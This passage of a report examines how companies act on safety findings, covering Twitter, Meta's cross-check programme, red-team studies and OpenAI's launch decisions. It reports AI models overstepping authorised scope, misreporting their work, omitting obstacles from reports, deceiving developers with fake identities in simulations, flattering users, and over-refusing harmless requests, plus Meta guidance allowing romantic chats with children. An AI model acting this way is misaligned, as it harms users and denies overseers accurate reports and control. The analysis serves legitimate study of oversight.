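Harvey's objection had some merit. The phrase has innocent uses, and staff can easily apply an unpublished rule unevenly when it depends on their reading of the context. If Navaroli was right about the jokes, the suspension on the morning of 6 January shows what can go wrong. The draft tried to limit that risk by reserving decisions for specialists and imposing no strikes. Navaroli had also argued against removals earlier in 2020, when she spent weeks persuading Twitter to stop taking down calls to protest against COVID restrictions.

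Twitter seems to have made little use of the experience. Outside lawyers interviewed the team for a review, but the team never saw the result. Juan Felipe Rincón, who became global lead for trust and safety policy in July 2021, told the committee's staff that he had "intentionally tried not to ask questions" about the response to 6 January. He said he would rather improve how Twitter made policy than question decisions about one event.

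### The exception that Facebook lost

Brian Fishman, who headed Facebook's policy on dangerous organisations, told the committee that Facebook should have responded more forcefully to the movement to overturn the election. He said it could have acted under its approved policy on coordinated social harm, as the investigators recount in Just Security, but executives chose not to use it. A few months later, a case about a prisoner in Turkey showed that Facebook had failed to apply another rule because it had misplaced it.

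When Facebook moved to a new review system in 2018, it failed to carry over an exception to its ban on supporting people it had designated as dangerous. The exception, written as internal guidance in 2017, allowed users to discuss the conditions in which such a person is confined. Facebook wrote it partly out of concern about the imprisonment of Abdullah Öcalan, one of the people it had designated. Öcalan helped to found the Kurdistan Workers' Party, an armed group that Turkey, the United States and the European Union list as terrorist. Turkey has held him on a prison island since 1999, for long periods in isolation. Facebook had never published the exception, so users could not notice that it was gone.

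In early 2021, a user in the United States posted Öcalan's picture on Instagram, which Facebook owns, and called for a discussion about ending his isolation. Moderators removed the post as support for a dangerous person. The user appealed to the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up and funds to review its content decisions. After the Board took the case, Facebook reviewed the post again, discovered that the guidance was missing and restored the post. By then the exception had been missing for about three years. In its decision, published in July 2021, the Board wrote that Facebook could not work out how many other posts it had wrongly removed in that time. The Board told the company to restore the guidance, explain the exception publicly and find out whether it had lost any other rules.

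The fault lasted so long partly because the moderators had followed their instructions correctly. Companies usually check moderators' decisions against the guidance or against other moderators' decisions. If a rule is missing from everyone's guidance, all the moderators will make the same mistake, and neither comparison will reveal it.

### Cross-check

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, also ran a programme that delayed enforcement for selected accounts. The Oversight Board learned of it in 2021 while reviewing Trump's suspension from Facebook. Meta didn't mention the programme in the material it first sent, and described it only after the Board asked whether Trump's account had been treated differently. That September, the *Wall Street Journal* published details from documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee. The Board complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming,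 and Meta then asked the Board for advice about the programme.

The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022, begins by noting that Meta was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its content rules. If 99% of them were correct, Meta would still be making a million mistakes a day. The 99% is only an illustration, because Meta had not given the Board a measured accuracy rate, but the possible number of mistakes explains why a company might want to review some posts a second time. Cross-check is meant to prevent only one kind of mistake, the removal of a post that broke no rule.

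When most people post something that Meta's software or a moderator judges to be against the rules, Meta removes it or puts a warning over it. When an account on the cross-check list does so, the post stays up and goes through as many as five reviews:

1. Software or a moderator flags the post.
2. A regional team with knowledge of the language and country looks at it.
3. A specialist team, which can weigh context and grant exceptions, decides whether to enforce.
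4. In difficult cases, that team consults policy experts and the legal, communications and public policy staff.
5. Senior executives may make the final decision.

The procedure makes it easier to leave a post up than to remove it. A single reviewer at any stage can end the process by finding no violation, but if the regional team finds that a post breaks the rules, the post only goes on to the specialists. Meta told the Board that for business reasons it generally preferred to err by leaving posts up, because of "the perception of censorship".

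The reviews took more than five days on average, but about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Meta also told the Board that posts get most of their views while they are fresh, so after five days nearly everyone who was going to see a post may already have seen it. The Board cites press reports that the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, and that a video drew 56 million views before Meta took it down, a delay Meta blamed on a backlog.

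Reviewers did often find the first judgement wrong. For listed accounts, they reversed between 30% and 90% of decisions, depending on the period. At 90%, cross-check would mostly have been protecting legitimate posts. However, Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

Ordinary users' posts were less likely to get a second review. Since 2021, an algorithm has also selected posts for review regardless of who wrote them, but Meta guaranteed a review only to listed accounts. If reviewers didn't get to an ordinary user's post within two to four days, Meta carried out the original penalty. Reviewers found no violation in 70% to 80% of the ordinary users' posts they did review, so many of the posts they didn't reach in time had probably broken no rule.

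Even a second review might not be enough, because most reviewers could not apply the rules that depend on context. The Board reports that only about 0.01% of the content flagged for enforcement went through cross-check to people who could. If that share applies to the Board's figure of 100 million enforcement attempts a day, about 10,000 posts a day reached those reviewers, compared with a million possible mistakes. An ordinary user whose post deserved an exception was in much the same position as the user who wrote about Öcalan, because the exception existed but the person judging the post couldn't apply it.

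Cross-check can also fail by leaving out accounts that need it. In October 2026, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta for removing an Instagram account of the "No Kings" protest movement before the US midterm elections. They asked why the movement's accounts were not in the programme, which would have ensured that a person reviewed the decision first. Meta blamed technological glitches, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026).

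### Who the reviewers report to

One of the Board's 32 recommendations was that the team that reviews posts of public importance should not report to Meta's public policy or government relations staff, or to anyone who manages relationships with the affected users. Public policy staff need politicians' goodwill, which gives them a reason to be lenient with a politician's posts.

Navaroli told the January 6th Committee about a similar case at Twitter. Her team had recommended ruling that a tweet by Senator Tom Cotton broke the rules. She said public policy staff contacted his office and tried to get him to delete the tweet and post a version that complied. Lawyers became involved, and Twitter left the original up without a label. She was giving one side of a dispute that her team lost, and her own lawyer stopped her from repeating the legal reasoning. Still, her account shows how staff can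 influence a decision without managing anyone on the review team.

Meta accepted the recommendation "in part". It promised to keep refining its safeguards against bias and said that it consulted many teams, including public policy, and that no single team determined the outcome. It did not promise the change in reporting lines the Board had requested. In reply to a separate recommendation about who chooses the accounts on the list, Meta said that its Global Operations organisation governed the list and had a different reporting structure from public policy. But Global Operations assessed eligibility for only three of the six categories. The legal and partnerships teams assessed the others, and partnerships is presumably close to the relationship management that worried the Board. Meta also pointed out that all its teams "ultimately ladder up to the same leadership".

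That last point is true of any company, and it limits what a separate reporting line can do. Twitter's safety policy team reported to the vice president for trust and safety, not to public policy, but if Navaroli's theory is right, political caution stopped its draft anyway. A separate line still means that the person who assesses a reviewer's work is not also trying to please a minister. Reporting lines later came into dispute at OpenAI too, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

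Meta went further on delay, agreeing to clear the backlog and set time limits for reviews. It said it already removed some extremely severe content before the extra review finished. It refused to mark protected accounts publicly, arguing this would make them targets.

### Unapproved, mislaid and delayed

Twitter's staff knew that their rule was not in force and said so for two months. Clearer information might have helped Harvey see why the lawyers wanted the rule, but the team mainly lacked the authority to act. It would have helped to require Harvey, by a fixed date, to approve the draft, send it back with the changes she wanted, or reject it in writing. The team also needed a trained decision-maker on duty on 6 January, whatever the rule said.

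Facebook had already decided in 2017 that people may discuss a prisoner's treatment, and it corrected the mistake soon after finding that this exception had been lost. It could probably have caught the loss in 2018 by running posts that the old guidance allowed through the new system and checking whether moderators still allowed them. Publishing the exception would also have given users a chance to notice the loss. The read-back that hospitals use at shift changes would work here only if the receiving side restated the exceptions along with the rule.

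With cross-check, Meta had the rule and reviewers who could apply it, but a post might do its harm before they reached it. Meta had the figures on delay and had decided how many reviewers to employ, so the delay was more a choice than an oversight. More reviewers would shorten the wait. Hiding a post during review would limit the harm at once, but it would also silence some people who had broken no rule, which could do serious damage to a news organisation or a candidate in the last week of a campaign.

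Outsiders had little chance of spotting these faults. People who saw a violent tweet in December 2020 could not tell whether Twitter had no rule against it, had a rule but had missed the tweet, or had read it and decided to leave it up. A congressional investigation brought out the story of Twitter's draft, one user's appeal revealed Facebook's lost exception, and a leak to a newspaper exposed much of how cross-check worked.

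## What red teamers say happens to their findings

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI for harm or worked closely with those who did. Two said their bosses had wanted the "blue team", the staff who defend a system and repair its faults, to win.

### Seventeen interviews in China

The researchers recruited through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked the first interviewees to introduce others. They accepted only people who had dealt with harmful output from AI models, so they excluded two who tested AI in textile factories, where a fault would damage cloth rather than hurt a user. After using two interviews to refine their questions, they held 15 more, which lasted 46 minutes on average. They asked about daily routines, tools and stress, and about dealings with other departments before and after someone identified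 a risk. Two researchers then labelled passages in the transcripts by topic, producing 266 labels in 31 categories. From these they drew three patterns in how organisations weaken red teaming: resistance, inertia and what they call "mediocracy".

Resistance depends a lot on timing. Eleven interviewees said that red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it began just before release. Developers can change a system's architecture fairly easily while it is still a plan. In the last week before release, the same change can delay the launch, and somebody has to admit that months of work rest on a bad decision.

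One red teamer said his team attacked an AI system for predicting the weather. The team got it to produce entertaining fake disaster reports, which managers thought might help promote the product on social media. But the team also got in through a back door and paused the sensors linked to the system. The defenders couldn't fix this because the weakness lay in the architecture. The red teamer said the managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. Another red teamer said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

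The managers may have had a good reason to stop an attack that switched off sensors, particularly if anyone was relying on those sensors. Ren and colleagues give only the testers' side. Both men worked for outside testing firms, whose bosses have a client to keep happy, so staff testers may face different pressures. A woman who tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up described tension inside a company, where people joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. Her team's early results fell short of what Apple required for its App Store. Her managers could not overrule Apple, which probably made the faults harder to dismiss.

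The paper uses "mediocracy" to mean doing just enough to stay out of trouble. One interviewee worked on a social media platform whose AI system writes comments under users' posts. He and three colleagues each checked for a different set of banned keywords, and their discussions stayed within those lists. An outside expert who tested a chatbot for a government project received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Such tests would miss the hypothetical chatbot that helped a girl hide an eating disorder, since it could do so without using a forbidden word. Testers would then have no finding to hand off.

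An engineer at an e-commerce company said it would "aim to be the second least" compliant in AI safety, because regulators were unlikely to single it out and the safest company would give its customers a worse experience. By contrast, a team testing an AI therapy service arranged for counsellors to see test users who showed signs of distress.

Testers get stuck in familiar approaches when they know the system and its defenders too well. One interviewee said that red teamers who know how a model was trained look for faults that follow from the training, and so fall into the defenders' traps. The expert on the government project recalled a manager telling testers to use their imaginations. The manager assumed that engineers would already have fixed any attack documented online, which a retest would have confirmed or disproved.

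These two accounts of inertia come from a university researcher and an outside expert, not from company staff. Five of the 17 interviewees were university researchers, and two of those five described taking findings directly to regulators, which bypasses the handoffs inside a company. Fifteen of the 17 were men, fifteen were under 30, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. Only one was a product manager, and none worked only on defence. Recruiting through acquaintances may also have brought in people with similar complaints. The keyword lists, some of which government agencies helped to compile, may reflect Chinese regulation more than practice at AI companies elsewhere. The study is good evidence that these pressures exist, but it can't show how common they are, even in China.

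### Microsoft's cycle of breaking and fixing

*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Kumar, Zunger and colleagues, 2025) draws on the work of a Microsoft red team formed in 2018. The team only identifies risks, while product teams have the staff and money to build the fixes. Microsoft calls red teaming a first step, which other groups follow with work to measure, manage and govern the risk. The red team therefore has to hand each finding to at least one other team before anyone fixes the problem.

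Microsoft sends repaired systems back to the testers. Kumar and colleagues call this a break-fix cycle, in which rounds of attack and repair continue until the system withstands a wide range of attacks. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how this worked for a family of small language models. Staff collected examples of safe behaviour, trained the models on them and ran automated tests to choose the best versions. The red team, which worked independently of the trainers, then attacked those versions. Its findings helped determine what the trainers worked on next, and they wrote new examples aimed at specific risks it had reported. Microsoft repeated the sequence several times.

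After several rounds, the models gave 75% fewer harmful answers on average. Microsoft measured this with prompts the red team had used, and the trainers had written some training examples in response to the red team's reports. The figure therefore partly reflects how well the models had learned from those reports, and new attacks might succeed more often. When the red team tested Phi-3.5-MoE, a later model in the family, it found that role-play over several messages could still draw out sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages it tried.

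A fix can also make a model refuse harmless requests. On a public test, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the harmful prompts but also 26.4% of the harmless ones. The larger Phi-3-medium refused 79% of the harmful prompts and 12.4% of the harmless ones. A red team that retests only for harm will approve a repair even if it makes a chatbot turn away a parent who asks how to recognise an eating disorder, so someone has to check separately for refusals of harmless requests.

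It makes sense for the people who found a fault to check the repair, because they can tell whether the fault is gone or remains in different wording. The invented company lost this check when its tester's contract ended.

The arrangement makes testers somewhat less independent, though. With each round, they learn more about the defences, which is how the inertia in Ren's interviews begins. They may also gain a stake in the repair. One company tester in China said that he designed the attacks, analysed the results and then suggested improvements to other departments. If he later tests a fix that he proposed, he is judging his own work. Microsoft reduces this second problem by leaving the repairs to others, but Kumar and colleagues also see promise in "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together continuously. That should speed up repairs, but it also brings the testers closer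 to the people whose work they judge. A company could get some of the benefits of both familiarity and independence by having the original tester replay the attack and then giving the system to someone who has never seen the fix.

### When nobody tracks the fix

A retest can happen only if somebody has kept track of the finding. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that a company has to record the problems its testers find, rank them by risk, fix them and verify that the fixes cause no new problems. Without this, they write, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". In their view, a company doesn't have to deal with every risk that testers identify, and a manager who reads a finding and knowingly accepts the risk has used the red team properly. Red teaming becomes performative when a company announces that experts tested its product but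 nobody had to decide anything about the results.

Majumdar and colleagues argue from principle and from cybersecurity practice, and do not count how many companies fall short. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) also draws on cybersecurity, where testers and the organisation that hosts them usually agree in advance on the scope of the test and on who will report what to whom. It recommends that AI red teams do the same. The host would keep the red team informed about the disclosure of a flaw, and the red team would consider asking if it heard nothing. The paper cites a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract a model's training data. OpenAI patched the flaw, but Google later released models with the same flaw, which tracking inside one company would not have prevented.

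Such records have no common form. *Security practices in AI development* (2025), drawing on an earlier review, notes a lack of standards for how testers structure their reports, what they disclose and how anyone evaluates the fixes. Kumar and colleagues also encourage other red teams to develop tools that make findings easier to summarise, track and communicate. Smaller companies are unlikely to have solved this problem if a red team with Microsoft's resources still wants such tools.

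A tracker is also of little use if the tester has no standing to press the case. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) examines red teaming as labour, including who does it and on what terms. Employees have secure jobs but may be unable to refuse an assignment, and a non-disclosure agreement may keep them from raising concerns in public. Outside experts sometimes work in exchange for free model access or prestige instead of money. Companies also pass the work to contractors, often overseas. The essay draws a parallel with content moderation on social media, where companies long kept both the work and its psychological harm hidden. All four authors work at Microsoft Research, but they used no internal company information, and the essay is not an empirical study.

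Ren's interviews supply some of the missing evidence. One red team consisted of four part-time interns. On a government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. At the e-commerce company, after men complained or left, managers gradually gave the testing of AI-generated pornography to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Another tester said that staff had to look after their own mental health. These conditions are bad for the testers and probably for their findings. An intern who has left can't check whether anyone fixed a fault, and a junior tester will find it hard to insist that a fault matters when a senior engineer disagrees.

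### Reports that software writes

AI agents are now taking over much of this work. For *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) interviewed four practitioners about a system in which agents help people test a shopping assistant. One said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents". Another wanted to replay a successful attack under the same conditions after a fix, which is the retest that Microsoft's cycle provides.

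The four disagreed about which findings to prioritize. One put privacy, fairness and policy failures first because her team would escalate them however rare they were. Another started with the most frequent kind of failure, and a third with the most severe. The same report could therefore go to the top of one person's list and the bottom of another's.

Park and colleagues also had 71 people test the assistant with and without the agents' help. Testers counted 14.2% of their attacks as successful with help and 4% without it. But the testers decided what counted as a success, and on messages that the software had flagged, they chose the same category of failure as the software 96% of the time. Some of the increase may therefore come from testers accepting the software's judgment. The agents also drafted reports, and testers submitted 150 of 160 unchanged. These reports were about three times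 as long as those people wrote alone, but one tester admitted, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". A policy writer who receives such a detailed report may assume that a person weighed the severity. Park and colleagues recommend recording which parts an agent wrote and what the tester changed.

Other recent research describes the profession similarly but has less detail on individual findings. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of studies, finds that responsible AI work has become more professional and routine, though many practitioners still lack training and support from their organisations. Researchers also struggle to get access to companies. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues sought interviews with people who make or use red-teaming datasets. Only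 three of the 16 industry practitioners they invited agreed, and 15 of their 22 interviewees were PhD students.

None of these studies measures what share of findings leads to a change. To find out, a company would have to log every finding, including any that testers dropped after a hint from a manager, and record whether staff fixed it, retested it or accepted the risk. Even a high share would be hard to interpret, because testers may have reported only faults that were easy to fix. As Sinha and colleagues point out, many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix, so "fixed" may only mean that an attack now takes more effort. For now, outsiders can learn more from individual findings that became public, such as the results of Meta's red team or the doubts that OpenAI's expert testers had about a model update in April 2025.

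## OpenAI: two launch decisions, April 2025 and September 2026

Before OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, some of its expert testers said the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it four days later, because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them even when that could hurt them. The fullest record of the decision is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). The company wrote this account of its own decision within days and gave no test scores, but much of it is unflattering to OpenAI, which makes those parts easier to believe.

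Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, collects examples that users posted. When one user told ChatGPT about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". Outsiders can't verify every such post, but OpenAI doesn't dispute the pattern and wrote that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

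### How thumbs-up ratings changed the model

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answer on qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The relative weights of the signals shape how the finished model behaves.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an invented example, a user says they plan to quit their job tomorrow with no savings, and the model can respond with candor or with praise. The last two columns show the combined score when the thumbs signal makes up 30% and 50% of the total.

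| Answer | Main signal | Users' thumbs | Thumbs at 30% | Thumbs at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Flattering | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.0 |

The main signal scores the candid answer higher throughout, but training favours flattery once the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings carry enough weight. OpenAI believes that something like this happened, and that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It still considered the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

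The update also brought in fresher data and changed memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Staff had tested the changes separately, and each looked beneficial. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it suspected that the combination caused the problem. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, also blamed the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

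### What each check found

OpenAI described its checks as they stood that spring. It called only the safety evaluations "blocking".

| Check | What it examined | Could it block a launch? | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness, on prepared test sets | Not described as blocking | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model came across to experienced staff | Not described as blocking | Some unease about tone and behaviour |
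| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | Yes | No failure mentioned |
| Tests for hallucination and deception | Invented facts and misleading answers | Seldom, as staff mainly used them to track progress | None given |
| Severe-risk tests and red teaming | Dangers such as bioweapons, and unknown faults | Listed under safety evaluations, for the most advanced models or, in red teaming, risky new products | None given |
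| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Not described as blocking | Users seemed to like the model |
| Sycophancy test | | | OpenAI had none in its launch process |

The tests that could block the launch mostly covered attempts to misuse the model. A lonely user who wants encouragement isn't misusing it, so the update could pass those tests and still do harm.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April OpenAI began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI acted fast once it had evidence from its whole user base, but it had missed or discounted the evidence it could have had earlier.

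### A rule without a test

OpenAI's policy writers had already covered sycophancy in the Model Spec, the public document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. It says "don't be sycophantic" and, in a passage that Georgetown Law reproduces, that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. An evaluator could test this fairly easily by asking questions neutrally, asking them again with a mistaken opinion attached, and counting how often the answers change. Georgetown Law links to two public collections of sycophancy tests.

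That kind of test would have missed some of April's worst answers, because questions such as whether to quit a job have no factual answer. The Model Spec calls for the model to behave like a "firm sounding board" on such questions, and a person or another model would have to judge whether it had. Still, even a crude score would have put the word "sycophancy" in front of whoever approved the launch, whereas in April the model could break a published rule without failing any test.

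OpenAI also had researchers studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model echoes its user, but it admitted that their work was not yet part of the deployment process. To turn research into a test that can block a launch, someone has to choose what to measure, decide what score should stop a release, and persuade a product team to accept the delay. In its account, OpenAI does not mention anyone who had that job.

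The testers came closest to catching the problem. They were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well, but several were more concerned about the new tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". Framed that way, the decision was bound to go against the testers, because they had only an impression to set against numbers that favored launching. The engineers who asked for pictures of Columbia's wing during its last flight were in a similar position.

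OpenAI could also have delayed the launch for a few days to find out what was bothering the testers. It could have asked each tester for the conversations that felt wrong and shown them to the researchers who studied emotional reliance. Those researchers might well have recognised the pattern. The company's account describes only a choice between launching and withholding.

### The case for launching

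The decision was more defensible than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and any change of personality will probably feel odd to people who know the old one well. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they felt that way about most of them, their doubts in April were weak evidence of a problem, and a company that stopped for every such doubt would release very little. The offline tests and the response of real users both looked good. OpenAI could also reverse the update in about a day, which limits the harm from a mistake.

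Georgetown Law is harsher, writing that OpenAI proceeded "despite recognized issues". That slightly overstates the case, since the testers had noticed that something was odd but had not identified what it was. The brief also cites a *Financial Times* report from that April that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing, but offers no evidence that the cuts affected this update.

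A better objection is that the two favourable results were weaker evidence than they seemed. The offline tests did not measure sycophancy. The A/B test counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn them, so a sycophantic model would do well on that measure. The testers' vague impression was therefore probably the best evidence OpenAI had about sycophancy. Microsoft's test of its Phi-3 repairs had a weakness similar to that of the A/B test, because it reused the red team's prompts.

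The risk was also known. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 Anthropic study that found that models trained to predict human preferences often favour a well-written sycophantic answer over a more accurate one. OpenAI could reverse the update, but that would not undo the effects of advice that someone in a crisis had already followed.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and announced several changes. Most importantly, it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block one. It also committed to blocking launches on indirect measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that rule, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update.

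OpenAI also said it was adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It said it would announce even subtle updates. It had not done so in April because it expected users to notice little.

In its commitment, OpenAI did not say how many testers had to object, or how strongly, to block a launch. Nor did it say who would weigh their objections against the numerical results or who could override a block. In July 2025, Georgetown Law was still asking who had authorised the April launch. It also noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

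### The cancelled Astra release

OpenAI's next publicly known decision of this kind concerned an agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software. On 28 September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed it that day. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the model was due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It would have succeeded GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September.

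Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in how it told users about its work. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that Jain told the *Journal* the model had scored worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not identify. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model would go beyond a request without checking back for directions. Most of the coverage relies on the *Journal* or Jain, so it provides little independent confirmation.

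Laziness matters here because fixing either fault can worsen the other. An agent that gives up whenever a file is locked is useless, but one that has learned to persist may look for a way around the lock. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task "hits friction" (quoted in Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). As in April 2025, an improvement that users would probably have welcomed came with a fault they might not have noticed.

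The news reports do not say who made the decision, or whether the failed tests would have stopped the release automatically. OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day, which suggests that whoever made the decision made a real sacrifice. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but calls it "incredibly worrying" that a private company was making it, since a competitor with the same results might launch. Jackson also expects some people to dismiss the announcement as publicity, and points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

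OpenAI planned to build safer versions from the same base model. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the next release, on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation.

### Whether the 2025 reform worked

In April 2025, OpenAI used its tests for deception mainly to track progress. But in September 2026, it cancelled a major release partly because a model had given misleading reports about its own work. The cancellation is consistent with OpenAI's promise, since deception was one of the behaviours it had said it would treat as blocking.

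The evidence that the promise caused the cancellation is weak. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian Medicare portal and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and, by its own account, strengthened its "alignment training and thresholds". The week before the cancellation, it also halted some training with external tools. Under that much scrutiny, OpenAI might have cancelled an agent that exceeded its authority even without the earlier complaints about a flattering chatbot.

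The evidence was also of a different kind. The hard part of OpenAI's 2025 promise was letting testers' unease override good results. GPT-6.1 Astra had bad results, at least on the two evaluations that Jain mentioned. Researchers may also have had qualitative doubts, but no public evidence shows that these decided the matter. The real test of the reform would be a model that users love and that scores well on every metric, but that a few experienced people feel has something wrong with it. The public evidence on the September 2026 decision mainly shows that OpenAI had begun to measure a different risk and was willing to act on the result.

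OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the earlier Astra model, already included one group of tests on obeying restrictions and another on avoiding deceptive interactions with users, which closely match Jain's two complaints. Its chapters on safety, health, hallucinations and alignment have no heading for sycophancy, but they include mental-health tests with simulated users that may partly cover it.

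Well-chosen tests can still miss the behaviour they are meant to catch. In OpenAI's own evaluations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than the older GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. On the day of the cancellation, however, the UK's AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models, for example by creating fake identities to deceive developers. The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, Jackson reports, but a researcher at the institute said it also attacked targets it had stated were real. The two sets of tests used different tasks, so both results can be right. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, and its successor failed partly by comparison with it.

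The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, Sol, raised the same problem. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. Mowshowitz was not very reassured by the similar scores because he already considered GPT-6 Astra poorly aligned. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces, and extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions.

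OpenAI therefore shipped a model that was worse than its predecessor in one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. That may have been reasonable, since the company disclosed the fault, had a partial remedy and saw improvement in the other area. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, outsiders can't tell whether that model had failed by a much wider margin or OpenAI had become more willing to accept the risk.

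## Meta: chatbot rules for minors and the red-team results

OpenAI had a published rule against sycophancy but no test for it. Meta had a policy against chatbot content that sexualised children, but the company instructed staff in internal guidance to accept conversations that it later said the policy prohibited.

The guidance was a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The news agency Reuters revealed it in August 2025, in a story that Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The Standards defined what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine.

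The Standards allowed a chatbot to hold romantic or sensual conversations with a child and to praise a child's looks. They did not allow it to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable or, as *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* notes, to describe sexual acts to a child during role-play. The policy writers had evidently considered the danger and drawn the line between romance and explicit sex. They added that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

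Meta removed the passages on romance and flirting with children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said those policies prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors, and acknowledged that Meta had enforced them inconsistently. Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters questioned, and it declined to share the new version.

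### How guidance can overrule a policy

Suppose a contractor rates a chatbot's flirtatious reply to a user who says he is fourteen. The policy prohibits the reply, but the contractor works from the Standards, which allow it, so she marks it acceptable. Training on her ratings makes similar replies more likely. A supervisor who checks her work against the Standards finds no mistake. Facebook's loss of its exception for discussing prisoners went unnoticed for much the same reason.

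The Standards also weakened their ban on hate speech with an exception so wide that the ban covered little. The exception let the chatbot write statements demeaning people for characteristics such as race, including an argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

Habits from moderating social media may have played a part. A company has some reason to be lenient with users' posts, and Meta had told the Oversight Board, during the Board's review of cross-check, that it generally preferred to err by leaving posts up. Evelyn Douek, who studies online speech regulation at Stanford, told Reuters that a platform allowing a user to post troubling material is different from the platform producing it.

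Meta's word "erroneous" could describe a drafting mistake that the approvers missed. People who approve a 200-page document may not read every example, and staff may add examples later. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, US senator Markey (2025) asked how staff added examples to the Standards and who approved them. He also asked whether red teamers used the document or could see it. If red teamers scored answers against faulty guidance, they would have recorded some harmful answers as passes.

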